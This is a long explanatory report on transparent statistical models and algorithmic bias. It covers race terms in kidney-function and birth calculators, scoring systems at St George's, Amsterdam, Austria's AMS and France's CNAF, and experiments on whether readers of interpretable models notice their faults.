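The retellings present the experiment as an accident. Gwern quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network, meant to learn the difference between dogs and wolves, learned to look for snow and grass instead. Even the term "neural network" is only half right, because the researchers trained a logistic regression on inputs taken from inside one of Google's image networks. A logistic regression is normally readable, but its coefficients mean little to a reader who cannot tell what they multiply.

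Ribeiro and colleagues had an unplanned example in the same paper, which is much better evidence than the wolf example but less memorable. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on its own test data and 57.3% of the time on new web pages, where guessing would have scored 50%. It relied on things like authors' names and message headers. Other researchers had published classifiers with the same problem without realising it.

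### Signs of a weak story

Vagueness is the easiest sign to check. The tank story has no agreed date, named model or document. Girouard's story has a publication date but no audit date or named product. For the Evolv story, readers can find the company, the client and the year, but not the scoring formula.

Changes in the details are weak evidence that a story is false, because true stories change too. O'Neil's version of the commuting story differs from Walker's about as much as one tank story differs from another. But earlier versions of the commuting story are more specific and lead back to a newspaper report from the time, while the tank story leads back to a question that nobody answered.

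A moral that fits too neatly is a reason to doubt a story, but only a weak one, because people pass on the neatest examples, and so even the true stories in circulation will look unusually neat. If the résumé tool had favoured people who wrote "Excel" and "2009", Girouard might never have mentioned it and nobody would have repeated it. There is more reason for doubt when the person telling the story also sells the remedy, as MacGregor does.

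The tank story fails the first of the report's five questions, since there is no good evidence that the faulty model existed. The husky classifier existed and an explanation exposed its fault, but its makers never meant anyone to use it. Evolv's scoring was in use, and Evolv apparently left out one input for legal reasons. Only in the Jared story does inspection lead to a refusal, and that story depends entirely on one lawyer's account of a client he did not name.

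People who repeat such stories often reply, with some justification, that the failure is real even if the incident is not. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Gwern's readers about a project in which his students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a map of the image areas it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book".

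An invented case is not evidence of how common or how serious the failure is, and the tank story suggests that the failure is total. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, which is a large loss, but the program had still learned something about cars.

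## Medical formulas whose race terms were printed for years before removal

The hiring stories are hard to check because nobody outside the companies has seen the models, but journals printed some medical models in full. Doctors often use formulas short enough to fit on one line. Researchers fit these formulas to data much as they fit a logistic regression, so the formulas count as transparent models. For years, several of them gave different results for Black patients. The best documented one estimates how well the kidneys work.

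### How race entered the kidney formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of plasma the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly is slow and invasive, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate, called eGFR, has to account for muscle mass, because a muscular person can have high creatinine and healthy kidneys.

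The MDRD formula, which most American laboratories came to use, dates from March 1999 and is named after a study of diet in kidney disease. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) describes how the researchers measured GFR in 1,628 patients and fitted an equation to data from 1,070 of them by stepwise regression, which keeps an input only if it improves the fit enough. Race was kept because Black patients had a higher measured GFR than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The abstract lists "nonblack ethnicity" among the factors linked to a lower GFR, so readers could learn from the abstract alone that the equation included race.

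The regression predicted the logarithm of GFR, so a coefficient of about 0.166 for Black patients became a multiplier of e^0.166, or 1.18. Medical Algorithms, a reference site, gives this figure for the original six-input version. In a later four-input version, the multiplier was 1.21.

In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI fitted a new equation to 8,254 people from ten studies. The American government's kidney institute still lists it in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. With creatinine (Scr) in milligrams per decilitre, it is:

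eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms give the curve different slopes at low and high creatinine. The 1.159 means that Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher, on average, than others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

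The data behind the race terms had weaknesses that the equations do not show. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware report in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (2023) that staff in the 1999 study assigned race by skin colour and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic and 17 Asian patients as white. Of the roughly 2,600 Black people in the 2009 data, 1,807 came from a single study of patients with high blood pressure and kidney disease but without diabetes.

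A regression can find a difference like this but cannot explain it. The 1999 paper supported its finding with the remark that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies cited for this had poorly chosen samples and no validated way of measuring muscle. The 2009 paper also treated race, along with age and sex, as a stand-in for muscle mass, though neither equation includes a measurement of muscle.

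### An estimate of 18 that became 20.9

In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20. The 2009 equation gives a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.69 an eGFR of 18.0 if he is recorded as white, so he qualifies. If the laboratory records him as Black, the equation multiplies that result by 1.159, which raises his eGFR to 20.9 and makes him ineligible to start accumulating time.

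The multiplier raised a Black patient's eGFR from below 20 to above it if the estimate without it was between 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159) and 20. If a patient's eGFR fell by two points a year, it would take about 16 months to cross that range. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that their eGFR fell below 20 sooner when calculated without the race term.

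Some doctors could see the effect of the race term without looking up the equation, because some laboratories reported two eGFR figures side by side, one for a Black patient and one for a non-Black patient. The Organ Donation Alliance (2023) accepts a record of both figures as evidence in its guidance on correcting waiting times.

### From objections to a new equation

Researchers had published doubts about the muscle explanation before the 2009 CKD-EPI equation came out. In 2008, researchers tested whether body composition explained all of the racial difference in creatinine among dialysis patients and concluded, HealthDay reported, that something besides muscle contributed. Mohottige and colleagues describe later studies in which the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana. If the multiplier reflected something biological that Black people share, it should have worked there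 too.

In August 2020, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published *Hidden in Plain Sight* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, probably the objection that reached the most doctors. They listed race-adjusted tools from several branches of medicine, including a heart-failure score that adds three points for patients who are not Black, for no stated reason. On kidneys, they argued that Black Americans already had more kidney failure, and that a higher eGFR could delay their referral to a specialist or a transplant list. They wrote that as long as the cause of the creatinine difference was uncertain, doctors should prefer practices that might reduce inequities to practices that might worsen them.

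This is a rule about which mistakes to risk, and it would apply even if the multiplier made estimates more accurate. Vyas and colleagues also report that defenders of the adjustment warn that ending it might lead doctors to overdiagnose and overtreat Black patients.

By 2020, some hospitals had dropped the race term from the equation for estimating kidney function, after pressure from their own clinicians. That year, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the term. In March 2021 the two organisations declared that race is a social construct, not a biological one, and later that year they recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that omits race.

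The hospitals that acted early had deleted the multiplier, which gave Black patients the same estimate as everyone else. CKD-EPI instead refitted the equation to the same 8,254 people without race as a variable, so the other coefficients changed too. The 50-year-old man now gets 19.1 whatever his race, which lets him start waiting for a transplant if he is Black and is up from 18.0 if he is white. White men of his age whose old estimates were between just under 19 and 20 moved above the threshold and had to wait longer to qualify.

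### What removal did to accuracy

CKD-EPI compared the equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR (Black / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
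| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% / 90.8% |

For Black participants, the new creatinine equation's error was about the same size as the old one's but in the opposite direction. It also introduced an error for the other participants, for whom the old equation had almost none. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 points to 7.6, so someone who judged the equations only by that gap would have kept the race term. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value changed less, rising slightly for Black participants and falling by three percentage points for the others.

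The table is a poor guide to the transplant threshold of 20, though, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

Adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, removed most of the trade-off. The equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C has no race term, and by the 30% standard it is closer to measured GFR in both groups than the 2009 creatinine equation. It requires a second blood test, which many laboratories did not routinely run.

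The change also affected many people who were not transplant candidates. An eGFR below 60 is one of the usual signs of chronic kidney disease. CKD-EPI estimated that the 2021 equation raised the number of Black American adults below 60 from 2.1 million to 2.7 million and cut the number of other adults from 14.8 million to 11.3 million. A lower estimate can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. A higher estimate can have the opposite effects. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply deleting the multiplier would have put about 981,000 more Black adults below 60, a larger increase than the 2021 equation produced.

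*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* is the fullest defence of the old term. It cites a national survey in which Black participants had 11% more muscle than white participants on average, and points out that the multiplier never implied that Black people have better kidneys, only that they have more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function. The arithmetic supports this argument more than critics tend to allow. If 11% more muscle produces 11% more creatinine, the equation's exponent makes the correction 1.11^1.209, or about 1.13, which would account for most of the 15.9% increase applied by the 1.159 multiplier. The dialysis study suggests that muscle is not the whole explanation, but it does not rule muscle out as a contributor.

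Even a correct average would not settle whether to use race. A thin Black patient got the same 1.159 multiplier as a muscular one, and a muscular white patient got no adjustment. Defenders of the multiplier mostly ask which equation comes closest to measured GFR in each group. Its critics also ask whether a doctor should treat someone differently because of a group average, and which group should bear the remaining error. Better data could answer the first question but only partly answer the other two.

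### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned race-based eGFR calculations starting July 27, 2022. The ban did not help Black patients whose waiting time had already started too late. In January 2023 the network therefore told hospitals to find the Black candidates on their lists who would have qualified sooner without the race term and credit them with the lost time.

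By July 2023, more than 6,100 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023). By June 2025 the total had passed 21,000, with a median gain of 1.7 years. This was a large correction, since the wait for a kidney averages three to five years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The January 2023 rule seems to have led to more transplants for Black candidates. Khazanchi and colleagues, whose study HealthDay (2026) summarises, analysed 181,314 transplant candidates before and after the rule. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. ConsultantLive reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for non-Black candidates, although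 these kidneys are scarce and moving some patients up the list could have left others without a transplant. The researchers did not assign the policy at random, so other changes in the same period may have contributed to the increase.

The correction depended on old records. According to the Organ Donation Alliance, a hospital had to document that a candidate's eGFR had been over 20 and would have been 20 or less without the race term. The formula was simple enough for anyone to redo the calculation in seconds, but only if someone had kept the old creatinine result.

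### The birth calculator

Doctors use another published model, a 2007 calculator, to advise women who have had a caesarean section about trying for a vaginal birth next time. It estimates the chance of success by logistic regression. According to the coefficients listed by Vyas and colleagues, being Black lowers the score by 0.671 and being Hispanic lowers it by 0.680, while an earlier vaginal delivery raises it by 0.888. If a woman's predicted chance were otherwise 70%, recording her as Black would lower it to 54%.

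The original study had also found that marital status and type of insurance were associated with success, but the developers left both out. Someone reading the calculator could see the race terms but would have needed the study to learn about the two omitted factors, which might have suggested that race was standing in for social circumstances.

Vyas and colleagues worried that low estimates would discourage doctors from offering Black and Hispanic women a trial of labour. If a woman has a repeat caesarean instead, her estimate is never tested. The developers released a version without race or ethnicity in 2021, the same year as the new kidney equation.

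### Why a visible term lasted 22 years

Doctors had been using the race term in the kidney formula since 1999, so it was not a discovery in 2020. The formula's developers had included it deliberately and explained why. The asthma rule, by contrast, surprised the people who read it. Readers notice a fault in a transparent model only if something in it looks wrong, and a race adjustment did not look wrong to most doctors.

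Mohottige and colleagues write that people believed the 1999 kidney equation had advanced equity because it drew on a more diverse group than an earlier formula. That formula, from 1976, came from 249 Canadian men whose race the researchers did not describe. Twenty years after the 1999 equation, critics asked whose transplants the same kind of multiplier would delay. New studies such as Zelnick's helped their case, but anyone could have calculated the effect in 2009 by multiplying 18 by 1.159. A change in how doctors judged the use of race probably mattered more than any new fact about the equation, and it came in a year when racism was at the centre of American public debate.

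The reason for the change is much clearer from the record here than for the pneumonia network or Amazon's tool. The task force was formed to reconsider race, and the equation it recommended left race out, so there is little doubt that the race term caused the replacement. The old equation was also in daily use across the country and affected patients.

Having a readable formula did help once people wanted to change it. Critics could work out exactly which patients the race term moved across a threshold, hospitals could delete one number without waiting for a new model, and the transplant network could recalculate old estimates. An opaque model that took race as an input would have allowed some of this if someone had kept a working copy, because a hospital could run it twice with the race changed.

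The delay continued even after agreement on the new equation. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions. In *From Equation to Equity*, McGovern (2026) described adoption by health systems as uneven that October, five years after the task force's recommendation.

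## Public scoring systems examined by officials and journalists

The race term in the kidney formula stayed in use for 22 years, largely because most people who could read it saw nothing wrong with it. Public bodies also score people, to decide whom to interview, train or investigate. In four European cases, employees, officials or journalists found out how the scores worked. Anyone who had the code could read these systems, but reading the weights did not by itself end the use of any of them.

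### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, in London, received about 2,000 applications a year and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. A member of staff, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to make the first selection. He studied how his colleagues graded application forms, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program was making the whole first selection. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives this account.

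Franglen therefore wrote the weights by hand, and no account mentions an automatic training procedure. But he wrote them to reproduce past decisions, as a learning program would have done with the same forms. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that the program agreed with the staff in 90 to 95% of cases. This is a different measure from a correlation, and it is less impressive than it sounds because a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the staff about 75% of the time. Neither measure could have revealed a bias that the panel shared.

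According to Spectrum, a non-European name worsened an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three on average. *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) gives matching figures. Joe Collier was a senior lecturer at the school. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering an application. The screen had fields for the applicant's sex and ethnicity, but the application form did not mention race, so someone had to guess it from the surname and place of birth. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19. The score rose to 37 when Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman.

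The difference of 18 is the sum of 15 and three. High scores evidently counted against applicants, because Evans said the white man would get an interview and the woman would not. (Spectrum describes the opposite, with the points subtracted from the score.) Collier changed two inputs and watched the result, without reading any of the program. Nobody reports trying this test on the pneumonia network.

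Other people had looked at the program earlier without stopping it. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans complained in 1984 that it discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", according to an internal memo that Collier quotes. Spectrum also describes a review by staff who were worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions and would make little difference.

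Spectrum adds that Collier went to the authorities after hearing about this review. Collier's own account, which describes the chance visit to Evans's office, is better evidence because he was there, although he published it 34 years later.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had changed its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). According to Lowry and Macpherson's summary of the report, the school had discriminated by race and sex, and as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview for those reasons alone. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school offered places to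 three people it had previously rejected.

The commission also criticised the staff, because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias. In an early official argument for inspection, the commission recommended that everyone involved in selection by computer should be responsible for finding out what the program contains.

The written rules also made the discrimination much easier to prove. Lowry and Macpherson point out that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School, so other schools may have been worse. Nobody could check by auditing outcomes, because no one had recorded applicants' race. The Westminster's selectors had not written their preferences into a program, so there were no written rules to examine either.

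### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had far more data about its applicants and set out to avoid this kind of result. Its Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and referred those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

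Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them several versions of the model and results from live applications, according to the Pulitzer Center. They confirmed that Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model described earlier. Its 15 inputs did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background, although the designers knew that other inputs might act as proxies for these.

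The city trained it on past investigations. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four ways of comparing the original model's results for Dutch citizens and others.

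| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants in every row except the third, where it looks harsher on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than others.

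No model could have satisfied all four standards. Dividing the second row by the fourth gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which is 53.0% of Dutch applicants and 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants. If a new model wrongly flags exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, as the city's standard requires, it flags 28% (15/53.0) of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37% (15/40.3) of the non-Dutch ones.

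To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training files so that some counted more than others. For example, suppose investigators had labelled 200 of 500 Western files and 300 of 500 non-Western files as worth investigating. The 200 labelled Western files could each get a weight of 1.25 and the other 300 a weight of 0.83, while the 300 labelled non-Western files get 0.83 and the other 200 get 1.25. After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so using an input that merely stands in for nationality improves the model's fit much less. The city's actual weights raised and lowered the same groups of files as in this example.

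This succeeded on the earlier applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project. The Dutch government's register of algorithms, in its entry *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date, presumably because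 the live pilot had finished by then.

Smart Check therefore ended because of an outcome audit and its own poor performance. Lighthouse Reports does not describe anyone finding the bias in the model's curves. The model had no curve for nationality, so finding the bias there would have required knowing which of the 15 inputs correlated with nationality and how strongly. The excess of flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, since the training files contained a far higher share of problem cases than ordinary applications do. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal in who was wrongly flagged harder to explain, even though the model was readable.

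The city's openness helped outsiders check its work. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. It could not exactly reproduce its own earlier figures, which leaves some doubt about the details, but the main results agreed with its internal reports.

### Austria's employment service

In Austria the model's builders printed the weights themselves. The public employment service, AMS, wanted to predict which unemployed people would find work, and commissioned the research firm Synthesis to build the model. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, give a logistic regression for the chance that a person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. Part of it reads:

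score = 0.10 − 0.14 [woman] − 0.13 [aged 30–49] − 0.70 [aged 50 or over] − 0.15 [care duties] − 0.67 [health impairment] + …

The baseline person is a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a steady work record and no earlier spells with the service, living in a district with good job prospects. His chance is 52%. An otherwise identical woman has a chance of 49%, which falls to 45% if she has care duties. A woman of 50 or over without care duties has a chance of 32%.

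The input for care duties applied only to women, so it did not lower the score of a father who looked after his children alone. Holl and colleagues state this restriction in their list of inputs, and their count of 81,000 possible combinations confirms it, since the total would be 108,000 if men could also have care duties.

Critics read the negative coefficients as discrimination against women and older people. But whether a lower score harmed someone depended on how the service used it. AMS sorted people into three groups and planned to concentrate its most expensive help on the middle one. The top group required a predicted chance above 66%. If the young man in the baseline had registered with the service once before, for less than six months, he would have a 68% chance and be in the top group. A woman with the same record would have a 65% chance and be in the middle group, where she could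 expect more help than he could.

People with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days within two years went into the bottom group, which was to receive cheaper support. At this threshold, a negative coefficient could instead reduce the help a woman received, by moving her down from the group that received the most. The service used a separate equation for the two-year period, so the number of women affected cannot be worked out from the seven-month coefficients.

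Some of the other signs look odder than the one for women. Someone who had registered as unemployed in three or four of the past four years, but had still worked most of the time, had a predicted chance of 89%, against 52% for someone who had never registered. The likely reason is seasonal work, since builders and hotel staff often lose their jobs every year and return to them. Having taken part in one of the service's own programmes lowered the score. Basic support, for example, reduced the chance of the man with one earlier registration from 68% to 54%. The support did not necessarily do harm, because the service may have given it to people who already had poor prospects. That would be treatment confounding, as in the asthma rule, but with the opposite sign.

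The coefficient for women may also have reflected the labour market accurately, if employers were less willing to hire them. As with the pneumonia model, it would then be useful for forecasting but not for deciding whom to help, because that decision depends on how much each person would gain from a course or a subsidy.

The printed equation was only part of the system. Synthesis built separate versions for young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers, and others for people who had been unemployed for some months. Another version of the regression included a term for every pair of inputs, so no single number gave the effect of being a woman. Publication still helped researchers at Austria's institute for economic research, who rebuilt the profiling and used it to sort people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into the three groups (WIFO (2022)).

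In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered AMS to stop using the system from January 2021, when AMS had planned to launch it nationwide. Its main reason was that the law did not give AMS a sufficient basis for profiling job seekers in this way. The Federal Administrative Court set the order aside in December 2020. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly established how far the score determined AMS advisers' decisions.

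By the time of the order, the coefficients had been public for almost two years. They drew much of the criticism and may have helped bring the system to the authority's attention. But the authority could have raised the same legal objection even if the coefficient for women had been zero.

### The French family benefits score

French campaigners have raised a similar legal question at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Each month CNAF, the national family benefits agency, gives every claimant a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that they have been overpaid. Amnesty International (2024), one of the organisations that brought the case, says the scoring affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

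On 27 November 2023 the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net published an analysis of the algorithm and its weights, which the member of parliament Catherine Couturier took up in a written question to the government (Couturier, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*). The association objected that signs of poverty, such as having a low income or receiving the minimum-income benefit, raised the score.

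The weights it published were not the ones in use at the time. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, explains that the agency was then using a version from 2018, and that the campaigners had still not seen that version's variables or weights in early 2026. The public debate was therefore about an older model, and critics had to assume that the 2018 version worked in much the same way.

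The same brief describes an outcome audit, which is better evidence about the 2018 version. CNAF had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, but by 2025 its statistics department had compared the highest-scoring 5% of claimants with all claimants in 2024. Recipients of the minimum income, housing benefit, the allowance for lone parents and the allowance for disabled children, among others, were over-represented in the highest-scoring group. The department found the same for a new model that CNAF was preparing.

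CNAF replied to the court that the study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature du Net answers that the study covered every claimant, so sampling error cannot explain the result. It also argues that the top 5% must include nearly everyone the score selects for a check, because in 2021 CNAF made 254,158 such checks among 13.66 million households, or 1.9%. That is a reasonable argument about who faces investigation, but the comparison, as the brief describes it, measures only the share of each group that the model flags, which is the first of Amsterdam's four standards. It does not show how many of the people flagged had received the right amount.

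CNAF also defends the pattern itself. It told the court that its targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects fewer households with no income at all. Someone with a variable wage and several means-tested benefits has more chances to be overpaid than someone who receives only a flat child allowance, so the weights may well be accurate. As with the commuting data at Xerox, people largely disagree about whether an agency should act on an accurate pattern.

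The campaigners argue that a weight with an odds ratio above 1 for a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, because it makes an investigation more likely. They base their claim of indirect discrimination on the audit of the highest scores. On direct discrimination, CNAF responds that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The campaigners reply that using a fact to calculate benefits does not justify using it to decide whom to investigate.

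As in Austria, the court also has to consider whether the score amounts to a decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA that a probability score can be such a decision. CNAF says its inspectors do not see the scores directly. But they receive the files in order of score, and they check almost all the files in the top 1%, according to ethics committee minutes that the campaigners quote. If CNAF chose the same number of households at random, each would have about a one in 54 chance of being checked.

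In January 2026 CNAF introduced the new model and published its source code, the first time it had done so for a version in use. Its press kit said that changes to the benefit rules had required a new model and that CNAF had left out the most sensitive or questionable variables. Claimants had been receiving income declarations with the amounts already filled in since March 2025. A household that twice corrected its quarterly income downward by €150 was 2.9 times as likely to be in the target group, according to the October minutes of the ethics committee (CNAF (2025)). According to the minutes, such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but a claimant who corrects a real mistake is also rated as riskier.

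Until March 2027, CNAF will calculate one score for the months before the change and another for the months after it, and combine them. So anyone can now read the weights, but they have to follow four programs to work out one household's score.

In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication but argued that transparency alone was not enough. Minutes show that members of CNAF's ethics working group had warned in November that a debate about choosing households at random instead would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). In January 2026, EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* reported that the campaigners expected a hearing that spring. In another press kit in April, the agency was still presenting the new model as a tool for finding both overpayments and money it owed to claimants.

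Public criticism may have influenced which variables CNAF removed, but CNAF says it built a new model because of the benefit reform. It still uses a score, even though campaigners have read an old version and anyone can now download and read the current one.

### The five questions applied

| | St George's | Amsterdam | Austria | CNAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model exist as described? | Yes; an official inquiry confirmed it | Yes; the city released its code and results | Yes; its builders printed one version | Yes; the current code is public |
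| Was it transparent? | Yes, to staff with access; Franglen wrote the rules by hand | Yes; it was an explainable boosting machine | Yes, but the printed equation was one of several | Yes, but the 2018 version remained secret while in use |
| Did inspection reveal the fault? | Some staff saw it without stopping it; changing one applicant's details exposed it to Collier | No; an outcome audit did | The disputed coefficients were visible in print | Partly; an internal outcome audit added evidence |
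| Did the fault cause the decision? | Yes | Partly; the model also performed poorly | Not directly; the order concerned the legal basis | Unclear; CNAF cites benefit reform as well as discrimination risks |
| Was real deployment at stake? | Yes; four years of admissions | Yes; three months of live applications | Yes; a nationwide launch | Yes; millions of households |
| What happened to the model? | Halted | Edited, then halted | Halted by order, which the courts then disputed | Replaced by another scoring model |

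## Experiments and recorded reviews: how often readers find the fault

The cases so far became known because somebody eventually objected to something in a model. When people read a model, see nothing wrong and go ahead with it, usually nobody writes about it. The committee at St George's that approved the admissions program is known only because of the scandal that followed. Experiments can partly fill this gap, because researchers who know where a fault is can count the people who miss it.

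### The price of a third bathroom

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, which adds up a price much as logistic regression adds up a score. In the "clear" condition, they saw the model's coefficients, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the "black-box" condition, they saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The researchers also varied the number of inputs, giving some people a model with only bathrooms and floor area and others a model with eight inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. For any given model, both conditions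 showed the same predictions, so only the display could explain a difference in people's answers.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. After practising on ten apartments, each person priced twelve more. The first ten were ordinary, and the last two had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model priced both too high because it gave full value to every bathroom. In the three-bathroom apartment, which the researchers had invented, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price for a home of only 726 square feet.

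Participants tried to guess each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients guessed best, so they had understood how it worked. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not (p = 0.003). On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, although those with coefficients were further from the actual sale price. People without a model gave lower prices for both apartments than people who had one.

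On the ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. People who saw the two coefficients were no more willing to accept it than people who saw the eight-input model without its coefficients.

The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the country, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared. The researchers suspected that people in the earlier experiments had been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning,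 but the researchers found no significant difference among participants who were warned.

People often cite this work as evidence that transparency makes mistakes harder to notice, which is a fair summary for people pricing one apartment after another. The experiments measured whether participants corrected a price. Nobody asked them whether $350,000 was a sensible value for a third bathroom, or let them change that value. The researchers, who had the time and a reason to look for faults, found this one by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used that finding to choose the odd apartments.

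### Four faults in census data

Data scientists who check a model before release are in a position more like the researchers'. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a GAM and its curves. The other five had an opaque model with plots of Shapley values as a post-hoc explanation. Kaur and colleagues had built four faults into the data.

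| Fault in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced by 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |

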